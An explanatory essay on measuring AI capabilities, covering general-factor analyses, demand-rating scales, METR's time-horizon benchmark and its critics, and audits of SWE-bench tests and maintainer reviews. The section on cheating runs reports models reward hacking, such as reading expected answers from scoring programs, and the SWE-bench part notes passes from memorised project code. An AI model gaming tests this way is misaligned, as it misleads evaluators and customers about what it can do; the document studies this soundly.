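Model size and release date can produce strong correlations between skills without any shared ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, those who read better also tend to run faster, because both skills improve with age. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation would probably be weak. Suppose two skills of AI models each have a correlation of 0.85 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. They would then have a correlation of 0.85² = 0.72 with each other, almost exactly the median that Epoch found.

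Epoch acknowledges the problem. Its data on one measure cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough in time that benchmarks could rank some of them differently.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a model's size from its ability. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, so its main factor may simply reflect size. Scaling laws predict performance from size but leave out measurement error, such as wrong answer keys. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences several capabilities, which produce the benchmark scores, with some error.

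Kearns ran two experiments on results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. In the first, Kearns's model did better than factor analysis on measures of fit that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. In the second, the capabilities in Kearns's model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than "observational scaling laws", which reduce benchmark scores to a few components and use these to predict other results.

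These results are a good reason to distrust a general factor from an analysis that doesn't control for model size, but they don't prove that no general ability exists. If larger models learn almost everything better, size may cause a real general ability, and controlling for size would hide much of it. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the analysis on the leading commercial models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

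Comparing two copies of a model, one with extra training in a single skill, would be more decisive than another set of correlations. Epoch suggests an easier check, which is whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general factor. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing what it was trained on.

### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts with the questions instead of the scores. It defines 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

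| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and forming concepts; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
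| Other sources of difficulty (2) | How unusual the question is; how much work it involves |

The last group of ratings covers things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder to get completely right than one, but they don't require better arithmetic. Another rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

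Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings that five people agreed on. The ratings show that some benchmarks test more than their names suggest. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more level-5 questions would push that percentage below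 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

Unlike an ability score from item response theory or factor analysis, the result doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. It also allows simple diagnoses. If a question requires level 4 logical reasoning and a model is at level 2, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject.

The profiles of the 15 models give some evidence for several abilities. Larger models did better on the knowledge scales, while models trained to write out a chain of thought did better at reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. In some pairs of models, each scored higher than the other on some scales, which a single ability can't explain. The finding about understanding other minds is less certain, because only about 300 questions tested that ability. All the models are now old. The best model, OpenAI's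 o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the test had too few hard questions to measure strong models well.

The researchers then used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right had been given a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged across models, with more weight for the better ones, the predictions scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

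A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones. It needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model it made predictions about, while the predictor that used the ratings needed four seconds on an ordinary processor. The ratings-based predictor performed worst for reasoning models on new benchmarks, which is a concern because those models most resemble today's.

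The comparison with average accuracy is a weak test. An average gives every question the same chance of success, so it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and scores exactly 0.5. A fairer baseline would give each model one ability and each new question one difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of their specific scales could predict success about as well as the full set, so a useful profile may need far fewer than 18 numbers.

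### The same answers under three theories

An evaluator has to decide what the test answers are evidence of before choosing how many abilities to report. *Position* argues that every test score depends on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Models A and B show how much the choice can matter.

Under the average-score theory, capability is the expected share of correct answers, and any difference between this share and the observed score is random error. Every question counts equally, so A and B are equally capable.

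Item response theory with one ability could rank either A or B higher, because its estimate gives more weight to questions with steeper slopes. A ranks higher if the clock questions have the steeper slope, since it answered more of them correctly, and B ranks higher if the arithmetic questions do.

Skill-mastery theories, such as the model with slips and guesses, treat capability as a list of skills that a system has or lacks. If a system with a skill slips 4% of the time and a system without it guesses correctly 20% of the time, the first should get about 48 of 50 questions right and the second about 10. B's results fit this model well, since it has mastered arithmetic but can't read clocks. A's 30 out of 50 fits neither case, which suggests that these skills are not all-or-nothing or that each group of questions needs to be divided further.

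The evaluator must also decide how skills combine. The station clock question requires both clock reading and subtraction, so B's perfect arithmetic can't make up for its weak clock reading. Other questions can be answered using any one of several skills, such as algebra or trial and error.

*Position* tested the theories on seven models with public weights and eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but the scores did not always mean the same thing. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at recognising sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

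The skill estimates were more sensitive to the researchers' choices. With one list of skills, a model's poor results at recommending films could lower only the estimate of its social reasoning. When the researchers added world knowledge as a separate skill and let skills depend on one another, weak world knowledge accounted for much of the poor performance, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers hadn't changed. Whether an evaluator concludes that a model "lacks social reasoning" may therefore depend on whether they listed another possible explanation.

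All three theories also assume that errors are random once ability is taken into account. This assumption is doubtful for language models, whose performance can shift systematically with the wording of a question or the surrounding text. *Position* tries to reduce the problem by asking each question in several wordings, but evaluators can't know how users will phrase their questions.

### How many numbers a decision needs

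A single index works well for tracking progress over several years. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether scores rise together because of one ability or because developers work on everything at once, as long as newer models keep improving in every area.

The general trend is much less useful for choosing between two leading models released in the same month, since they may also be similar in size. Differences like Claudiness matter more in that case. A buyer whose agent will operate office software all day should give more weight to tests of that work than to a small lead on the index.

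A buyer who already knows the tasks can test the system on them directly. A short profile of the system's abilities is more useful to an organisation that can't yet list its tasks, because the organisation can compare each new task's demands with the profile. It should still check the predictions on some of its own tasks, since even Zhou and colleagues' ratings were noticeably less accurate on new benchmarks.

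## Measuring ability by the length of the task

METR expresses an AI system's ability as the time a skilled person would need to do the same work, which is easier to understand than a score of 150 on an unfamiliar capability index. A system's time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks in METR's collection that take a skilled person an hour.

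METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, argues that agents often have trouble stringing many actions together even when they have the skills and knowledge for each step. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and couldn't repair its mistakes would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it would have the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate would double the length of task it could manage.

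### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes its results, describes the procedure.

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals in these fields to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For two people who took one hour and four hours, this is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
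3. The AI system attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which has a smooth S shape, to the system's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

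METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the curve. For p to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)^k must equal 0.25, which makes k about 0.585. For an eight-hour task, (480/289)^0.585 is about 1.35, so the predicted chance of success is 1/2.35, or 43%.

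| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because the odds fall this gradually, the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by more than 90%.

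Independent errors at each step can't explain such a gentle slope. If they were the only cause of failure, a system with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, not 27. The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for an AI system. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying failed tasks of this length would therefore help with only about a third of them.

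### What a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The 12 hours refer to how long a person would take, not how long the model can work unaided. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a system might finish a 12-hour task in two hours. It might also run for 12 hours and produce nothing useful.

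The model also can't do every job that takes a person 12 hours. By definition it fails about half the time at that length, and METR's tasks come from only a few technical fields. METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons in other fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Even within software, a task that METR rates at 12 hours may take much less time for an employee who has maintained the same program for years. METR timed professionals who were new to each task, so it compares them to a new employee or a freelancer.

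A task's length also differs from the total amount of work involved. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault, and the later steps make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

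### From 30 seconds to 12 hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure surprised even close followers of the subject. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls that in January she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. But Cotra doesn't take that estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

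The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the system can do and tasks it can't, and it had too few that this model couldn't do. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The rate of growth is much less uncertain. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is one doubling every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.5 months if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was only 5.3 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours. This twelvefold uncertainty about the latest model changes the estimated doubling time by only about two months because so many doublings came before it.

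METR fits its trend to many models, but the doubling time still depends on the period covered. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days using data since 2019 and 89 days using data since 2024. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year at the slower rate and 17-fold at the faster, so forecasts based on the two rates soon diverge.

Those estimates came from Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The change raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the figures for recent models fell by up to 20%. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that both come from the same version of the suite and the same analysis.

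By February, the best systems had nearly saturated the larger suite too, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues extended the suite in METR's update of 20 November. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended, such as the judgement tasks on which models did badly. The doubling time reported for the update is about 3.6 months, down from four, which raises the implied growth in a year from eightfold to tenfold.

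Adding longer tasks gives the suite problems that the best systems still fail, but timing people on those tasks is expensive. METR would have to pay several professionals to spend days or weeks on a single task, and some of their attempts would fail. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite had lengths measured from people's attempts, and METR estimated the other 26. As the suite moves towards longer tasks, the horizon depends more on experts' guesses and less on measured human times.

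### Runs in which the model cheats

In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answers in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs before deciding whether to change the score.

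If METR counts a cheating run as a success, it credits the model with a skill the model may not have. If it counts the run as a failure, it assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which may also be wrong. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but makes the result depend on the tasks where the model couldn't cheat or didn't try to. A customer who needs working software should prefer to count cheating as failure. To find out what the model could do, METR would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

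Scoring decisions like this matter especially because the success curve slopes gently. With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, adding five percentage points to the success rate at every task length would raise the 50% horizon by about 40%.

Memorised answers could inflate a horizon in the same way. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* examined 35 families of related tasks from HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original suite. Eleven had publicly available solutions, and in ten more the tasks themselves were public. Witkin can't show how much any model remembered, but even a small advantage would noticeably affect the horizon.

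### The people METR timed

Witkin's main concern is the human completion times. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, mostly from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole.

He also objects that METR paid the engineers $50–100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. An engineer who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that took four hours on average, an engineer on $100 an hour would earn $600 for succeeding in four hours, $700 for succeeding in five, and $900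 for being the fastest at three. Engineers with a chance of being fastest therefore had good reason to hurry, but the others did earn more by working slowly.

METR responds that the people it timed were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. This addresses doubts about their competence better than doubts about the sample size. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert with more context would need.

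*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much errors in the human times could matter. METR treats these times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in them widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages. If one engineer finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, the task counts as a two-hour task, although it would take many professionals longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28–47%.

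The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for most professionals. Recent horizons would then be too low, and real growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

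### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's researchers have listed ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, so the instructions have to be precise. No task requires dealing with other people or agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

METR also rated its tasks on 16 signs of messiness. According to Witkin, none of the models tested for the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result, since the messier tasks are closer to real work.

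That would have been a better guide for employers, though the messier tasks may also be longer, and a single percentage doesn't show how many of the failures come from length. METR accepts most of the criticism. It says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. It therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs.

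The benchmark's results distinguish systems that can fix a small bug from systems that can complete a day's worth of well-specified programming, so Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to name anything of substance that the benchmark reveals. The results don't show how either kind of system would cope with a client who changes the specification halfway through.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

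Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more fundamental objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. How long a task takes people depends on many things, some of which have little to do with how hard it is for a machine. People need longer to count the words in a longer passage, for instance, but an ordinary program counts them almost instantly. Marcus and Davis suggest that someone could put together two reasonable sets of tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right, which would make its four-minute horizon arbitrary.

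METR's definition of a task excludes some of these examples. Several people could divide a long passage and count the words in parallel, so METR wouldn't treat the count as a single long task. But a horizon still depends on the collection of tasks as well as the system, and METR found different horizons when it looked at other fields.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether human time predicts difficulty for AI within METR's own collection of tasks. They used a form of item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, then compared this difficulty with the human time. Overall, tasks that took people longer were also harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes.

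In that range, a small improvement can produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose a system succeeds on 50% of two-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is two minutes. A new version that succeeds three percentage points more often at every task length has a horizon of 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger improvement, even though the horizon grows by a similar factor.

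METR's usual curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve shared by all the systems, and their method predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's did. They dispute that each doubling of the horizon represents an equal gain in ability, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

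They recommend that anyone who publishes time horizons also publish two charts. The first plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes a human. If the points rise along a straight line, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. If the line has a flat stretch, a jump in the horizon across it reflects little gain in ability, and if the points are widely scattered, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The second chart shows each system's chance of success at several task lengths, so that readers don't rely only on the length at which that chance is 50%.

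These findings cast doubt on the 27-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5, because it lies near the end of the flat stretch. If success hardly changes as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes, a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the 80% horizon by a large factor. These findings may also help explain why The Decoder found the figure about the same as for older models, even though the 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded.

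### A higher success rate

Many users would consider a 50% success rate far too low. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could skew the result. If 2% of the tasks had broken scoring programs that rejected every answer, even a perfect system would never reach 99%.

Extending the fitted curve to a 99% success rate can't replace measurement. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects extrapolation far beyond the data more than the model's ability. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, but someone who needs 99% reliability has to measure it on their own tasks.

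### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam estimates 80% horizons of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI for work that people at the two companies gave to AI. He compares these with 80% horizons from METR's benchmark, where Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours. For newer models, he extrapolates using the rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times his estimate for OpenAI, and six hours, which is 41 times his estimate for Google.

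Some of this gap comes from how METR defines length. Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Dividing the gap by ten leaves factors of about 3.3 and 4.1. At METR's pace, systems would close the remaining gap in seven or eight months.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more, because if it is, the benchmark's trend can't be applied to real work even after a correction. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's benchmark predicted.

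OpenAI published success rates of 23% for tasks of two to four hours and 13% for tasks of four to eight hours in March, and 46% and 35% in October. These rates allow a rough check. A logistic curve through each month's two rates, using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, gives the horizons below.

| Horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
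| At 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend. On these figures, the agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. For real work, horizons may therefore grow at different rates depending on the required success rate, contrary to METR's expectation.

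The 80% figures in this check are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI's two rates cover. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have hidden progress on short tasks. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, but it uses tasks that nobody needed done.

### Comparing budgets instead of hours

A time horizon doesn't account for the cost of an AI system's attempts. METR has tried another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people do on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

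The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by the time of the trial. METR used interviews with two of the most active contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that a further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work.

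Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people with $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and contestants had already found the easy improvements, which may have put the agents at a disadvantage. Still, the result fits a pattern METR had seen before, in which agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people on larger ones. A project manager could use this measure to decide when to stop paying for more attempts, which a time horizon doesn't indicate.

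### Claims that a horizon can support

METR's data are good evidence that AI systems have quickly become able to do longer software tasks when the task is self-contained and a program can check the result. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in every estimate of how long the tasks take people would move the date at which systems reached a given horizon by only about five months.

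The data are weaker evidence for comparing two models released close together. METR's estimate was about six hours for GPT-5.2 and twice that for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts below GPT-5.2's estimate. A buyer could reasonably expect Claude Opus 4.6 to be better at long programming tasks, but not to handle tasks exactly twice as long.

Forecasts about whole jobs need assumptions that the benchmark can't justify. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived it from Anthropic's internal capability index, not from timed attempts at tasks of that length. Anyone who concludes that a company could hand a model a week of an employee's work is also assuming that the employee's tasks are as well specified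 as METR's and that a failed attempt does little harm.

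## From test scores to real work

A company that buys a programming agent wants working software that its staff can maintain. Current benchmarks measure something narrower, such as whether a code change passes a set of automated tests. A score helps the company only if code that passes those tests also tends to work in practice and be maintainable by its staff.

A test needs construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect the ability, or construct, it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes two ways a test can fail at this. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the ability, like a driving test held in an empty car park. Construct irrelevance means the score depends on something else, as when the examiner gives instructions in a language the driver barely speaks. Irrelevant factors are hard to detect because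 they can raise scores as well as lower them.

### Faulty tests of software repair

SWE-bench Verified has both faults. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the issue was resolved. It has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released this selection in 2024, after three experts had checked each problem.

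In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

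One problem comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails immediately. Another problem comes from a mathematics library whose developers fixed three faults in a single change. The model gets a description of only one fault, but the tests cover all three.

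A model can pass such problems only by guessing what the original programmer did or remembering it from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its chain of thought referred to the project's later release notes.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so under that assumption even a much better programmer could have scored at most 2.7 points higher.

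OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final judgements. By this method, 27.4% of all 731 tasks were broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same 286 tasks put the figure at 34.1%, and OpenAI settled on about 30%. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, which may have faults that the filter missed.

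Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too strict, but others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered poor coverage the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

Models can evidently pass some of the broken tasks. If no model could pass the 27.4% of tasks that the agents' review rejected, the highest possible score would be 72.6%. The best model reached 80.3%, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the agents' count, weak tests can explain only about half of these passes. In the other cases, the model probably guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the project's real code, neither of which is good evidence that it can repair software.

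### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even sound automatic tests miss much of what makes a repair good. The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request, into its code. They want code that works, is easy to read, and follows the project's conventions.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

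The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR scored the models relative to that figure. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the models' scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed those tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke something else or didn't fix the reported fault.

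The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human repairs. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR left this uncertainty out of its confidence intervals. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainers' objections. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

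METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good change. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, which selected problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct repair. METR asked only whether the tests had wrongly rejected any of these 31 changes, many of which were probably wrong anyway.

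AI-written code did better in real projects. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and made no further changes to 54.9% of those they merged. So 46% of all the requests were merged as submitted, which is close to METR's result. Much of the difference between 46% and 83.8% comes from revision, and METR's agents had no chance to revise their work. Developers may also have discarded the agents' worst work before submitting anything.

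However, a merge is weak evidence that anyone examined the code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no reviews or comments from anyone else. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and people's pull requests intended to improve performance. Projects merged 57% of the agents' requests and 65% of the people's. The median time to merge was less than two minutes for the agents' requests and 2.65 hours for the people's. A developer may have checked an agent's code before submitting it, but two minutes is too short for much of a review afterwards.

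### Two ways to justify a claim from a score

A developer might claim that a system is good at repairing software because it scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Researchers disagree about how to show that such a claim is valid.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, favours an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. They held that an ability gets its meaning from its relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. A nomological network is a set of such relations. The evaluator writes it down before designing the test, then checks whether the scores behave as predicted. For software repair, it might contain these predictions:

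- Scores agree with those from an independently designed test of software repair.
- Scores predict success outside the test, such as acceptance by maintainers.
- Systems with higher scores are also better at related tasks, such as working out what a long program does.
- Scores have little to do with irrelevant advantages, such as having memorised a project's release notes.

SWE-bench Verified does badly on the last prediction, since OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. The prediction about maintainers holds only in part, because they rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Agreement with SWE-bench Pro wouldn't be strong support. Both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from the history of existing projects, so they could agree because they share faults.

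When a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the benchmark or the network. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because researchers have only recently begun to check benchmarks carefully. This advice is less convincing when the network comes from human psychology, as in his main example, because abilities that go together in people, such as reasoning and working memory, may not go together in models.

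It is also hard to show that a score is unrelated to anything else, because newer models are better at almost everything. An evaluator should therefore check this by comparing models of similar age and size.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treated validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt his approach into four steps for AI benchmarks. The evaluator states the conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

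For example, a company might conclude from the 80% score that it should let the system repair its software without review. The table sets out the argument the company would need to justify that conclusion.

| Step in the argument | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system would score about 80% on new problems of the same kind | The model hasn't seen the test problems, and there are enough of them | 500 problems are enough, but all the leading models OpenAI tested had seen some of them |
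| It would do equally well on other repair work | Scores carry over to other projects and tests | Leading models at first scored only 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro |
| A change that passes the tests is a good repair | The tests cover what maintainers want | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes |
| The company should skip review | The time saved is worth more than the damage from bad repairs | The benchmark contains no information about either |

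The argument fails at the third step, however good the evidence for the other steps. We can still draw the more modest conclusion that the system is worth trying on repairs that an engineer will review.

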